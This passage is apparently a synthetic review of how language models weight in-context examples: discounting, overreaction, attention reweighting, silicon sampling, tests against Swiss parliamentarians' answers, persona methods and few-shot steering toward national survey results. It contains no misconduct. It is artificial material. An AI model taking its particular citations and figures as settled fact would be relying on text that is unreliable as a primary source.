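The fitted factors come from a sequence in which the coin changed halfway through, so they may not apply to other prompts. Discounting old flips makes sense when the coin changes, but a model might discount less when nothing in the prompt suggests a change. Sorting survey answers by group could look like such a change, and shuffling them would avoid this.

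Zhang, Yang and Wang (2025), in *Large Language Models as Discounted Bayesian Filters*, extended the test to a loaded die and to numbers drawn around a hidden average. Like Gupta and colleagues, they found discount factors below 1 for every model, which suggests that discounting isn't specific to coins. But they changed the die or the average halfway through, so their results don't show how strong discounting is when the source of the examples stays the same.

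The effect of instruction training is also uncertain. Gupta and colleagues conclude that instruct models generally discount more, but their table includes only three pairs of models, and one pair shows the opposite. They also put the instruct models' prompts in a chat format, so the comparison changes both the format and the training. Zhang and colleagues describe stronger discounting after instruction training as a consistent pattern in the same three model families. Strong discounting differs from a loss of steerability, in which examples have little effect. A model with a discount factor of 0.47 responds readily to examples, but mainly to the last few.

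### Overreaction to the evidence

*BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) tested seven instruction-tuned Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, on sequences of 100 flips of steady coins with a 25%, 50% or 75% chance of heads. Discounting alone would scatter a model's predictions evenly around the true share of heads, but the study found a different kind of error. The smaller models often stayed too close to 50%. The larger ones distinguished the three coins more clearly but often went too far, predicting close to 0% or 100% when the Bayesian estimate was much more moderate.

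The prompts also included the running totals of heads and tails, so the models didn't need to remember or count the flips. Even with these accurate totals, the larger models overreacted.

A simple way to describe this error is to raise the odds in the prompt to some power. The balanced prompt has 11 approvals and 9 disapprovals, or odds of 1.22 to 1. A hypothetical model that cubed these odds would give 65% approval instead of 55%, and one that took their square root would give 52.5%. Overreaction also inflates the effect of each example, so switching one disapproval to an approval would raise the cubing model's approval rate by more than 12 points instead of 5 points.

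Rotation does not remove this error, so a researcher would have to estimate the power separately, for instance from prompts with several different compositions, and then reverse its effect.

The number of flips per message also mattered, especially for small models. For Qwen 2.5 3B, the average distance from the Bayesian estimate was 26.4 percentage points when each flip came in its own message, 15.3 points with ten flips per message, and 18.2 points with all 100 in one message. A set of survey answers might therefore have a different effect as a single list than as a series of chat turns.

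Samanta and colleagues also ran a test closer to the opinion problem. They sorted film viewers into four types, gave the models each type's share of users and its average rating for 50 films, and then showed the models one person's ratings in sequence. The models had to identify the person's type and predict their rating for another film. Larger models identified the type more accurately, but their predictions were not reliably better. The equivalent failure in a survey prompt would be to identify the respondent as a rural voter but still poorly estimate that voter's opinion on a new question.

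### Abrupt changes

The effect of an example can also depend on how many came before it. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) gave models up to 128 example questions with answers that all fitted one character, then asked whether a new statement was something the models would say. In some tests the character was harmless, such as someone interested in science or music. The answer in character was "Yes" for half of the statements and "No" for the other half, so a preference for one word could not produce the result.

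The researchers found an S-shaped response. As examples accumulated, the probability of an answer in character rose slowly, then quickly, and then levelled off. They describe the curve with the formula

log odds = b + kNᵖ

where b is the model's starting lean, N is the number of examples, k is the strength of the evidence and p is below 1, so each new example adds less evidence than the one before. Llama 3.1 8B already leaned toward the harmless characters, and in some cases its response to the examples rose more sharply or levelled off earlier. The correlation between the formula's predictions and the model's answers on held-out data was 0.87. The larger Llama 3.1 70B shifted after only a few examples.

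Even if every example added the same evidence, its effect on the probability of an answer would depend on how probable that answer already was. If a model starts at 10% and each example adds 0.5 to the log odds, the fifth example raises the probability from 45% to 58%, but the thirteenth adds less than one point because the probability is already 98%. In a survey, a respondent's effect on a weighted mean depends on the weights, not on how close the estimate is to 0% or 100%.

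All the examples in these prompts fitted the same character, whereas a balanced prompt mixes people who disagree. The derivation behind the formula can be extended to mixed prompts, but the evidence then depends on the difference between the number of approvals and disapprovals, whereas a survey estimate depends on the share of approvals. Suppose a model starts at 50% and each extra approval multiplies the odds by 1.5. With 11 approvals and 9 disapprovals, it reaches 69%. With 55 approvals and 45 disapprovals, the same proportions, it reaches 98%. A value of p below 1 slows this growth but doesn't stop it.

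The coin and character experiments therefore suggest two ways in which a model might use a set of opinions. It could estimate the share of people who approve, so that a longer prompt makes the answer more precise, or it could infer which of two kinds of person is speaking, so that a longer prompt makes the answer more extreme. A researcher can tell these apart by doubling the number of examples while keeping their composition the same. Only the first resembles post-stratification. The second is a reasonable way to predict how one consistent person will answer, so it may be more likely when the prompt reads as if a single person gave all the answers.

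### Models that reason before answering

A prompt can also state a share outright, but in tests with coin flips, this influenced the older models less than showing actual flips. When Gupta and colleagues stated in the prompt that a coin landed on heads a certain percentage of the time, the base models mostly kept heads at 60% to 80%, whatever the percentage. The instruct models did somewhat better, particularly when the stated percentage was 0% or 100%.

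Newer models can overcome this when they reason, which means that they write out intermediate steps before the final answer. Nguyen, Jiang and Kong (2026), in *Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?*, gave models a few numbers drawn around a hidden average and asked for the next one. Some prompts also contained a sentence with the likely value of the average and the uncertainty of that value. The ideal prediction combines the two sources as

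(cm + nȳ) / (c + n)

where m is the stated value, ȳ is the average of the n numbers in the prompt, and c is the number of examples that would be as precise as the statement. The researchers measured how many extra examples would have reduced each model's error by as much as the sentence did.

The ideal predictor gained the equivalent of 34.6 examples from the most precise statements (c = 36). None of the five models tested without reasoning gained even a third of this. With reasoning, GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemma 4 31B matched the ideal. To check that the models used the stated precision, the researchers kept the values the same but described them as less precise. The gain fell to between 11 and 14 examples, in line with the ideal of 13.7.

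Doubt about a statement sharply lowers its value. When the prompt gave the statement a 10% chance of being wrong, the ideal gain fell from 34.6 examples to 5.0. GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.6 also matched this ideal when they reasoned, but showed a gain worth only about one example when they did not. A sentence about how a population tends to answer could count for dozens of examples or very few, depending on how reliable the prompt makes it seem.

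Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, found a similar contrast in a task about invented proteins. The prompt listed eight protein classes, the probability of each experimental result for each class, and up to six results. Without reasoning, the models' probabilities moved far from the exact Bayesian values after a few results. With reasoning, recent Gemma and Qwen models came close to those values, and their remaining mistakes were mostly arithmetic errors. Exact Bayesian updating on independent results gives the same answer in any order, so a model that does it correctly does not discount older evidence.

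Both tasks, however, gave the models the probability rules they needed. A prompt of survey answers includes no rule linking people's views on keeping a lost wallet to their views on a tax. A guessing game that Filbry and colleagues also used is a closer comparison. Models asked yes-or-no questions to identify an animal and had to judge for themselves how well each animal fitted the answers. Reasoning helped there too, but the results were less exact. The best model, Gemma 4 31B, remained mostly consistent with its own judgments for up to ten questions. Reasoning could therefore correct the weights of the examples without improving the inference from old questions to new ones.

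### Setting the weights inside a model

A researcher with access to a model's internals can assign numeric weights to the examples directly. Yang, Dai and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Demonstration Examples are Equally Beneficial*, did this by adjusting the model's attention to each example, and they tried two methods. One multiplies the attention αᵢ on each example by a weight wᵢ and rescales the results to sum to one:

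αᵢ′ = wᵢαᵢ / Σⱼ wⱼαⱼ

The other changes the scores from which the model calculates attention:

attention output = V · softmax((w ⊙ K)ᵀQ / √d)

Here Q represents the new question, K holds the vectors the model compares with Q, V holds the content the model can copy, and d is the length of the vectors. The term w ⊙ K multiplies each example's part of K by that example's weight, and the softmax turns the resulting scores into positive shares that sum to one.

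Scaling the attention is closer to survey weighting. If every example started with equal attention, ordinary survey weights would give each group its correct total. But attention is unequal, so the researcher would also have to divide each weight by the example's original attention, which varies across heads and questions.

Scaling the scores has a less predictable effect. If an example's original score is 3, a weight of 1.1 multiplies its attention by about 1.35 before rescaling. If the score is −3, the same weight multiplies its attention by about 0.74, so a weight meant to increase the example's influence would reduce it.

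Yang and colleagues had no population shares to match. They looked for the weights that would make the model most accurate, using only the examples in the prompt:

1. Hide the label of one example and have the model predict it from the rest of the prompt.
2. Repeat this for every example and average the log probabilities of the correct labels. This average is the masked self-prediction score.
3. Search for the weights that give the highest score.

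Each weight could take only three values: 0.9, 1.0 or 1.1 when scaling scores, and 0.8, 1.0 or 1.2 when scaling attention. With 16 examples, there are still about 43 million combinations, so the researchers chose the weights one example at a time and kept the best value at each step.

They tested the methods on eight text classification tasks with 100 random sets of examples each. For a model with 13 billion parameters and 16 examples, average accuracy was 73.0% without weights, 74.7% with scaled attention and 77.3% with scaled scores. Much of the gain came from one task, telling subjective sentences from objective ones, where scaled scores raised accuracy from 61.9% to 77.2%. On news topics, accuracy rose by 0.3 points.

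The method had little effect with four or fewer examples, and results still depended on which examples were in the prompt. It also requires access to the model's parameters, so it can't be used on models that a company offers only through an online service.

The larger problem for opinion research is that the best weights did not simply identify the best examples. The search favours weights that help the examples predict one another. On film reviews, examples weighted 1.0 gave an average accuracy of 65.2% when used alone, compared with 61.4% for those weighted 0.9 and 58.3% for those weighted 1.1. Examples at the beginning also tended to get more weight, and those in the middle less.

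If the examples were survey answers, the score would count each one equally. If 16 of 20 examples came from urban voters, four-fifths of the score would depend on predicting urban answers, whatever the urban share of the population. A researcher could multiply each example's log probability by its survey weight, so that urban and rural answers counted in proportion to the population. Yang and colleagues did not test this, and the score would still depend on predicting answers to the questions in the prompt rather than to the question of interest.

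### Attention and influence

Weighting examples through attention works only if attention controls influence, and the evidence on this seems to conflict. Gupta and colleagues built sequences with one coin's flips in the middle and another's on either side, then measured the model's attention to each part. Attention was almost uncorrelated with how far the model's estimate was from the Bayesian one (correlations of 0.02 and −0.03).

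In contrast, Zhang and colleagues report a correlation of −0.85 for Llama 3.1 8B in the die task, meaning that predictions fitted the discounted rule better when the model attended more to past rolls. The paper's introduction contradicts this, describing prediction quality as unrelated to attention. Attention and fit may also both change as a sequence gets longer, which could produce a strong correlation without any direct link between them.

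Yang and colleagues provide stronger evidence of an effect, because they changed the attention and observed the result. In a test with four film reviews, the best weights gave an accuracy 40 points above the worst and 15 points above no weights. Changing a few middle layers of the model worked better than changing all of them, while changes near the top or bottom had almost no effect. This fits Yu and Ananiadou's finding that about 1% of the attention heads account for most of the label learning. Adding up attention over many heads could therefore obscure the few that matter, which may be why Gupta and colleagues found no relation.

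Attention can change an example's influence, but the amount of attention is a poor measure of that influence. Researchers can measure it more directly by switching one example's answer, leaving the rest of the prompt unchanged, and recording how far the model's output moves. In a balanced prompt of 20 examples, the output should move by 5 percentage points wherever the example appears. This test does not require access to the model's internals, but if the model reports no probabilities, the researcher would have to estimate them from repeated answers.

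## Averaging over many prompts, tested on Swiss parliamentarians

A researcher can avoid some of the uncertainty about how examples combine inside a prompt by putting each respondent's answers in a separate prompt and averaging the model's outputs. The weighting then happens outside the model, so a group with 70% of the population counts for exactly 70% of the result. The order of the examples within a prompt can still distort each output, but it no longer changes how much each group counts.

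### Mixing groups or averaging outputs

Suppose group A makes up 70% of a population and group B the other 30%. A hypothetical model gives "approve" a probability of 90% when the prompt contains only group A's examples, and 20% when it contains only group B's. Averaging the two outputs by population share gives

0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 20% = 69%

This is the post-stratification estimator, with model outputs in place of each stratum's mean answer.

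A single prompt with 14 examples from group A and six from group B may produce a different figure. If the model combines evidence on the log-odds scale, the result is the weighted average of the two groups' log odds:

0.7 × ln(0.9 / 0.1) + 0.3 × ln(0.2 / 0.8) = 1.12

That corresponds to a probability of about 75%. If the researcher records only the most likely answer, the mixed prompt gives "approve" every time, and the simulated population appears unanimous.

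*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) discusses both rules as ways to combine experts' forecasts. Linear pooling averages probabilities, while logarithmic pooling averages log odds and typically does better on real forecasts. Experts forecasting the same event may each know something the others don't, so it makes sense to give a very confident forecast extra influence. But the share of a population that approves is, by definition, the weighted average of the shares in its groups, so only linear pooling gives the right answer for opinion shares.

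The gap between the two rules widens when one group is nearly unanimous. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes a "veto effect" in logarithmic pooling, in which one member who gives an outcome zero probability makes the combined probability zero. If group B's approval fell from 20% to 0.1%, the linear average would drop from 69% to 63%, but the log-odds average would drop from 75% to 37%, which is no longer a majority in favour.

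Real models may follow neither rule. Xiong, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Everything Everywhere All at Once*, gave three models prompts that mixed several tasks, with 20 examples of each in random order. In one test, the examples added two numbers and wrote the sum in digits, English, French or Spanish. A model that followed the mix would have given each version a probability of 25%. The models spread their probabilities over more than one task, but unevenly. Llama 3 70B favoured digits and Qwen 1.5 72B favoured English. When the examples named a country's capital, named its continent or put its name in capital letters, GPT-3.5 strongly favoured the capital city.

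A model can, however, mix tasks in proportion to the examples in its prompt. Xiong and colleagues also trained a small model from scratch on tasks that each required copying the character at a different position in a string. When half the examples came from one task and half from another, the model gave each answer a probability of about 50%. The large models' preferences may therefore come from their priors.

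Conflicting examples also cause problems. In *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning*, Jiao, Wang and Hu (2026) found that a single example with the wrong rule substantially reduced performance on tasks where a model has to infer a rule from examples. A model that weighted every example equally would have followed the rule that most of them supported. A balanced set of opinions contains many such conflicts.

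Averaging across prompts avoids mixing groups, but the researcher still has to interpret the outputs correctly. A researcher can build a linear pool from single answers by picking a respondent at random and then drawing one answer from the model's probabilities for that respondent. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) argues that a single answer from an instruction-tuned model is not a random draw from those probabilities. If a model always gave its most likely answer, and the probabilities of approval were 60% for group A and 55% for group B, the simulated approval rate would be 100% instead of 58.5%. Averaging the probabilities avoids this error, but some companies don't provide them for their models.

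### Silicon sampling

Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022), in *Out of One, Many*, introduced the approach of one prompt per person under the name silicon sampling. They gave GPT-3 a backstory, a short first-person description of a real survey respondent, and had it complete a sentence about that person's vote. The reasoning behind the method is that the distribution of votes has two parts:

P(V) = Σ P(V | B) P(B)

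V is the vote, B is the backstory, and the sum runs over all backstories. GPT-3 learned from internet text, whose writers don't match the electorate, so its P(B) is skewed. Argyle and colleagues replaced it with the backstories of respondents to the American National Election Studies, a long-running national survey. The model supplies only P(V | B), the probability of a vote given a backstory, and they state that the method depends on the model estimating this correctly.

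They tested it on three presidential elections. The backstories included race, gender, age, ideology, party, interest in politics and church attendance. The table shows the Republican share of the two-party vote.

| Election | GPT-3 | Survey | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 39.1% | 40.4% | −1.3 |
| 2016 | 43.2% | 47.7% | −4.5 |
| 2020 | 47.2% | 41.2% | +6.0 |

The backstories described the same people whose votes the survey recorded, so the differences reflect errors in P(V | B) rather than an unrepresentative sample, and reweighting toward the true population would not remove them. The error also changed direction between 2016 and 2020, so adding 4.5 points to the 2020 figure to correct for the 2016 error would have increased the 2020 error to 10.5 points. However, GPT-3's training text ended in 2019, and the 2020 backstories lacked two characteristics used earlier, state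 of residence and feelings about the American flag.

Argyle and colleagues also compared individual votes, treating any probability above 50% as a Republican vote. GPT-3 matched the votes of 97% of strong partisans in all three elections, but only 53% to 62% of independents, which is little better than guessing. A strong partisan's backstory nearly determines the vote because it names the party. Many moral questions have no predictor that strong, so the results for partisans may overstate how well the method would work on those questions.

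In another of their tests, the researchers gave GPT-3 eleven of a respondent's answers from the 2016 survey as examples, formatted as an interview, and GPT-3 supplied the twelfth. They measured how strongly each pair of answers was related, on a scale from 0 to 1. The average difference between GPT-3 and the human data was only 0.026, although positive and negative differences can cancel out in that average.

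### A questionnaire with 60 answers

In *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs*, Haller, Vamvas and colleagues (2025) used longer prompts and measured the remaining bias on each question. Their data were candidates' published answers to the 2023 questionnaire from Smartvote, a Swiss service that helps voters compare candidates. Of the 200 people elected to the National Council, the larger chamber of parliament, 192 had taken part. The researchers excluded losing candidates because they assumed the winners were more representative of the electorate.

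Their procedure, Questionnaire Modeling, has four steps:

1. Put one politician's yes-or-no answers to 60 policy questions in the prompt, in the questionnaire's original order.
2. Add one of seven statements about broader values. One of them holds that innocent people need not fear state security measures.
3. Record the probabilities that the model gives to "yes" and "no" as the politician's response to the statement.
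4. Repeat this for every politician and average the results.

The policy questions include the retirement age, nuclear power and military neutrality. The other six value statements concern the free market, redistribution of wealth, stay-at-home parenting, digitalisation, the punishment of criminals and environmental protection. Politicians had rated these statements on a seven-point scale. The researchers dropped neutral ratings and reduced the rest to "yes" or "no".

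For politician i, the model's probability of agreement is

pᵢ = P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no))

If aᵢ is 1 when the politician agreed and 0 otherwise, and n is the number of politicians, then

bias = (1/n) Σ pᵢ − (1/n) Σ aᵢ

A positive bias means that the model overestimates agreement. The researchers also calculated accuracy, the share of politicians whose real answer was the one the model considered more likely:

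accuracy = (1/n) Σ 1[âᵢ = aᵢ]

Here âᵢ is the likelier answer, and the bracketed term counts 1 for a match and 0 otherwise.

A model can do well on one measure and badly on the other. Suppose half the politicians agree with a statement and the model always assigns 51% probability to the wrong answer. Its accuracy is 0%, but its average probability of agreement is 50%, so its bias is zero.

Each politician has weight 1/n in these averages. If a sample didn't match its population, a researcher could apply ordinary survey weights to both averages without changing any prompt.

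### Accuracy and bias in larger models

The table shows the bias of three sizes of Llama 3.1, a family of open models from 2024. All three are the instruct versions, and the figures are in percentage points except for accuracy.

| Statement | 8B | 70B | 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| State security | +31.5 | 0.0 | −19.8 |
| Free market | −6.9 | +4.2 | +2.1 |
| Redistribution | +3.7 | +4.9 | −0.9 |
| Stay-at-home parenting | −28.9 | −26.5 | +2.2 |
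| Digitalisation | −73.1 | +0.9 | +6.8 |
| Punishing criminals | −26.4 | −18.8 | −1.9 |
| Environment | +30.6 | +10.8 | −1.3 |
| Mean absolute bias | 28.7 | 9.4 | 5.0 |
| Average accuracy | 64.1% | 83.9% | 88.8% |

Always choosing the majority's answer would have given an average accuracy of 61.6%, so the smallest model made little use of the politicians' other answers. The largest model was right nearly nine times in ten. GPT-3.5, despite its size, performed much like the smallest Llama, with an accuracy of 65.8% and a mean absolute bias of 30.8 points.

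A model that barely distinguishes between people can also have a low bias. The base version of Llama 3.1 70B had a mean absolute bias of 9.2 points, about the same as the instruct version, but an accuracy of only 54.5%. Its probability of agreement averaged 55% and varied little. The politicians split fairly evenly on most statements, so an answer near 50% was close to the average for those. The model did much worse on the two lopsided statements. About 30% of politicians agreed that a parent should stay at home, but the model gave 51%. About 89% agreed that digitalisation brings more opportunities than risks, but the model gave 65%.

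The 70B instruct model made the opposite error on parenting. Its average probability of agreement was about 3%, so its predictions almost entirely missed the minority who agreed. Its accuracy was 70.1%, the same as predicting "no" for everyone.

### Random answers and reworded questions

To test whether the politicians' views mattered, Haller and colleagues ran a control that replaced the 60 answers with random ones. They also had GPT-3.5 write 50 paraphrases of each value statement and measured how much the bias varied between them, using about a tenth of the politicians to save computing time.

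Without examples, the 405B model's bias had an average standard deviation of 30.1 points across paraphrases. Examples with random answers reduced this to 19.9 points, and examples with real answers reduced it to 11.5. For the 8B instruct model, the figures were 23.3, 16.5 and 16.2. The small model's answers therefore became more stable mainly because the examples showed it what kind of answer to give, while the large model also benefited from the answers' content.

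Random and real answers led to similar stability in several models but often to very different biases. Sometimes the direction of the bias changed, as it did for the 405B model on the free market. This is good evidence that the composition of the examples affects the output. It doesn't show how much a representative set of people corrects a skew, because random answers don't represent any group. A stronger control would compare all 192 politicians with a deliberately unbalanced selection, such as members of one party.

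The researchers also shuffled and removed examples, and found that the last example had a strong influence. Averaging over politicians does not remove this effect, because every prompt in the main test ended with the same question, about whether Switzerland should return to strict neutrality. A politician's view on neutrality may therefore have counted more than views on policing or taxes. Rotating the questions by a different amount for each politician would spread that influence without extra prompts.

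### Bias with a representative sample

The 405B model's bias was within one standard error of zero on five of the seven statements. The exceptions were state security and digitalisation. About 45% of the politicians agreed that innocent people have nothing to fear from state security measures, but the model's average was about 26%. The 19.8-point gap is more than five standard errors and accounts for over half of the model's total bias. On digitalisation, the model gave about 96% agreement, while the true figure was 89%.

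These errors are evidence against a full correction because the sample was already perfect for the purpose. The politicians whose answers appeared in the prompts were the same people whose average the model had to match, so the definition of bias simplifies to

bias = (1/n) Σ (pᵢ − aᵢ)

This is the average error in the model's predictions for individuals. No group is missing or out of proportion, so post-stratification has nothing to correct.

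As with a skewed prior, changing the mix of politicians could hide the error only by misrepresenting them as a group. Suppose the model gave an average of 45% to politicians who agreed with the security statement and 10% to those who disagreed, for an overall average of about 26%. To raise the overall average to 45%, the researcher would have to use only politicians who agreed.

The result doesn't depend on whether politicians are representative of the Swiss public, since Haller and colleagues compared the model with the politicians themselves. Ordinary voters might be harder to predict. Elected politicians belong to parties with known programmes, so 60 answers from one politician are probably a better guide to the next answer than 60 from a typical voter.

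The exact size of the remaining bias is less certain. On state security and digitalisation, the 405B model's bias had standard deviations of 26.1 and 38.4 points across paraphrases, compared with 5.3 or less on the other statements. A different wording could have produced a much smaller bias or a larger one. Every paraphrase used the same politicians, so a representative sample was not enough to determine the model's answer.

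The errors also had no common political direction. The researchers classified the biases as liberal or conservative, and only GPT-3.5's were mostly of one kind, liberal. Adding more conservatives or more liberals to the sample would therefore improve some of a Llama model's answers and worsen others.

### Describing values instead of listing answers

Later studies have tried to improve the predictions for each person. In *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas*, Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues (2026) also averaged probabilities over real respondents, but rewrote their answers as personas, descriptions of a person for the model to adopt. They used ten World Values Survey questions on matters such as religion, authority and social norms, and turned each answer into a sentence beginning with "You". They tested the personas on 35 other questions, in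 ten countries and with 12 models, including versions of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.

For most combinations of model and country, the value personas came closer to the country's average answers than either a demographic description or an instruction to answer as a typical resident. The gains were largest for countries that are probably less common in training data, such as Ghana. The error fell quickly with the first few personas and then levelled off, so the method may not need hundreds of prompts per question.

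The personas also did substantially better than prompts that listed the same answers as examples. This matters for reweighting because two prompts with the same composition can differ in accuracy depending on how they present the answers. Personas worded to discourage the model from drawing broader conclusions, such as inferring conservative views in general from opposition to homosexuality, were more accurate than those without such a warning, which a plain list of answers also lacks.

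Even with value personas, the simulated answers varied less than real ones. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's choices more random, increases the variety but also pulls the average toward the middle of the scale. If a model at a temperature of 1 gives the answers 1, 2 and 3 probabilities of 2%, 18% and 80%, its average answer is 2.78. At a temperature of 2, the probabilities become about 10%, 29% and 61%, and the average falls to 2.52.

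Abels and colleagues prevent this with a formula that adjusts the spread and holds the average fixed:

qₖ ∝ pₖ^(1/T) · exp(βrₖ)

Here pₖ is the model's probability for option k, rₖ is the option's position on the scale, and T is the temperature. The term β adjusts the probabilities to keep the average position the same as before. The researchers chose T for each question using human answers to the other questions.

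This calibration brought the spread of the simulated answers much closer to that of real ones, but by design it can't correct a skewed average. It also has no effect on yes-or-no questions, where the average determines both probabilities. It would have left the Swiss results unchanged.

### Selecting personas to match a population

Instead of using a survey's own respondents, a researcher can select personas from a large pool. Hu, Lian and colleagues (2025), in *Population-Aligned Persona Generation for LLM-based Social Simulation*, built a pool of more than 160,000 personas from blogs and social media posts. They had models answer a personality questionnaire as each persona, and compared the answers with those of a million people. Each persona received the weight

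wᵢ = r_human(xᵢ) / r_persona(xᵢ)

where xᵢ is the persona's set of answers, r_human is how common such answers are among people, and r_persona is how common they are in the pool. This has the same form as the survey weight Pₛ / Sₛ, but it compares answers instead of demographic groups. The researchers kept the 70% of personas with the highest weights, then drew 5,000 of them, favouring those whose answers were closest to real people's.

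They compared this selection with 5,000 random personas from the same pool. The selection's average error was 29% lower on the questionnaire used for matching (0.1862 versus 0.2634), but only 5% lower on three other questionnaires (0.2260 versus 0.2386).

One likely reason for the difference is that the weights depend on the model's answers, including its mistakes. If a model portrays everyone as too agreeable, the method selects unusually disagreeable personas to compensate. This corrects the output for that questionnaire, much as an unrepresentative set of examples can offset a skewed prior. But the same personas may not offset the model's errors on other subjects.

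A method can avoid this by setting the population before the model answers any questions. In *MetaPersona*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) collected results from more than 11,000 studies of human subjects, including population statistics and reported relationships between traits. For each new task, their system retrieves the relevant findings and uses them to generate personas. The accuracy of the answers still depends on the model.

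Evidence on whether a better match helps is mixed. Lee and Perelli (2026), in *Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation*, found that personas built from data on other subjects rarely did better than basic demographic descriptions, largely because the personas came from a different population. Assigning them accurately to the target groups substantially improved the results. Taday Morocho, Cima and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents*, had two open models make more than 70,000 predictions of Americans' survey answers and found no clear overall benefit from personas. Accuracy changed little on most questions but fell sharply on a few questions and for some underrepresented groups. Giving such a group its full population share would also give full weight to the model's worst estimates.

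Weighting also does little to correct the correlations between simulated people's opinions on different issues. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (Bang, Kim and Min, 2026) gave models the demographic and political profiles of real respondents to three American surveys. The simulated respondents followed their party too closely, and their opinions on unrelated issues were 1.6 to 4.6 times as strongly correlated as real people's. GPT-6.1-Sol, a recent OpenAI model, produced the most extreme results.

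The researchers measured the difference between simulated and human correlations. On a survey covering climate, taxes and three other issues, two samples of real people differed by 1.10. Personas had an error of 1.65 with Qwen3.8-27B and 2.64 with Gemma 4 26B, even after an adjustment that matched each party's answers to the survey. Reweighting the personas raised these errors to 1.67 and 2.66. Across both models and all three surveys, reweighting never changed the error by more than 0.02. The profiles already came from the survey's respondents, so the sample had little for reweighting to correct.

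Changing the personas worked better. Bang and colleagues gave each one a level of interest in politics, a set of values and, in many cases, specific disagreements with their party. They compared methods at 90% of the consistency that real people show when asked twice. At that level, the new personas had an error of 1.65 with Qwen, against 2.15 for the best alternative. The method was less successful with GPT-6.1-Sol, which applied each disagreement to every question on the same issue. After the adjustment for party, the method's error with that model was 2.22, higher than the 1.91 from just telling the model that real people often hold mixed views.

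## Steering a model toward one country's survey answers

A prompt can also present a whole country's answers as percentages, instead of one person's answers as in the Swiss test. Each example then combines the answers of everyone in the survey sample, so the model doesn't have to count individual answers or keep groups in proportion. A pollster can post-stratify the percentages before they go into the prompt. The model still has to infer the country's opinion on one question from its opinions on others, which survey weighting doesn't do.

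### The first experiments

Choenni and Shutova (2025), in *Self-Alignment*, used a simple version of this idea, with majority answers instead of percentages. They took 237 fill-in-the-blank statements based on the World Values Survey, each with two possible answers, such as "Religion is _ to me" with "important" or "unimportant". Before each statement they placed five others, filled in with the target country's majority answers. With the United States as the target, Llama 3 8B at first gave the majority answer in all ten attempts on only about half of the statements. The examples made the majority answer more frequent on 73% of the remaining 117 statements and less frequent on 18%. Examples with similar wording worked better than random ones, and shuffling the examples left the success rate at 73%.

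These figures probably overstate the benefit. They leave out the 120 statements that the model already completed correctly every time, where examples could only do harm. Some answers would also improve by chance, because a model that gave the majority answer nine times out of ten may well give it all ten times when tested again. The results varied more in other languages. With prompts in Romanian and Romania as the target, the examples improved 76% of Llama 3's imperfect answers and worsened 16%, compared with 59% and 33% for Mistral 7B.

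The method also pushes a model toward always giving the majority answer. If 55% of Americans agreed with a statement, a model would get the maximum score only by agreeing every time. Choenni and Shutova acknowledge that a target reflecting divided opinion might be more sensible.

Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, called their method few-shot steering. Their prompt names a group, such as Democrats, and gives the percentage of that group that chose each answer on five other questions, usually the most similar ones available. Compared with a prompt that only names the group, the examples reduced the error of every model except GPT-3.5. Models also stereotyped Democrats when predicting their interest in various books. They put the share of "very unlikely to read" answers at 13% on average, although the real share was 33%.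 Adding examples narrowed this gap considerably.

An average improvement can hide differences between groups. Simmons and Savinov (2024), in *Assessing Generalization for Subpopulation Representative Modeling via In-Context Learning*, asked GPT-3.5 how warmly various American demographic groups felt toward political parties, religions and races, on a scale from 0 to 100. Adding up to six examples from other demographic groups to the prompt lowered the overall error. However, the error fell for non-Hispanic White respondents but stayed nearly constant for the other racial groups.

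About three-quarters of the people in the survey data were non-Hispanic White, so randomly chosen examples usually came from that group. Simmons and Savinov suspect that this imbalance contributed to the difference, and they mention an alternative, stratified sampling, which draws examples from each group separately. Another of their tests suggests that balance alone wouldn't be enough. In that test, the prompt contained some of the target group's own ratings, and the model had to predict the rest. Beyond about six ratings, the error rose for non-Hispanic Black respondents but kept falling for White respondents.

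### The country's name and its percentages

Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025), in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, applied few-shot steering to ten countries and eight models, including GPT-5. They used 144 opinion questions from the World Values Survey and left out questions about facts, personal experience or the respondent's own country. The models wrote their estimates as percentages, a format called a verbalized distribution.

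The researchers measured the match with an alignment score that takes the order of the options into account. Confusing "very important" with "rather important" costs less than confusing it with "not at all important". For a question with N ordered options, the score is

1 − Σ |Mₖ − Cₖ| / (N − 1)

where Mₖ is the share of answers that the model assigns to the first k options, Cₖ is the real share in the country, and the sum runs from k = 1 to N − 1. This sum is the Wasserstein distance between the two distributions. The alignment score is the average over all questions, and 1 is a perfect match.

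Suppose the model's percentages for four options are 40, 35, 15 and 10, and the country's are 60, 30, 8 and 2. The running totals are 40, 75 and 90 for the model, and 60, 90 and 98 for the country. They differ by 20, 15 and 8 points, which add up to 43 points, or 0.43, so the score is 1 − 0.43/3, or 0.86. On a yes-or-no question, the score rises by 0.01 when the model's estimate moves one percentage point closer to the country's actual percentage.

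Liu and colleagues calculate a country's shares from unweighted counts of respondents, so any imbalance in the country's sample carries over to the target.

The experiment compared three kinds of prompt in English. The unsteered prompt shows the format using five questions with random percentages, and tells the model not to follow those numbers. The second prompt adds an instruction to answer as people from a particular country. The third names the country and gives its real percentages on five questions. Since all three prompts show the format, comparing the second and third nearly isolates the effect of real data.

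The table shows GPT-5's scores for eight of the countries. The last column shows its scores when the prompt is in the country's own language and includes the country's name and real percentages.

| Country | Unsteered | Country named | Named, with real percentages | Same, in local language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 0.835 | 0.895 | 0.900 | 0.904 |
| Germany | 0.883 | 0.913 | 0.898 | 0.922 |
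| Japan | 0.874 | 0.888 | 0.892 | 0.905 |
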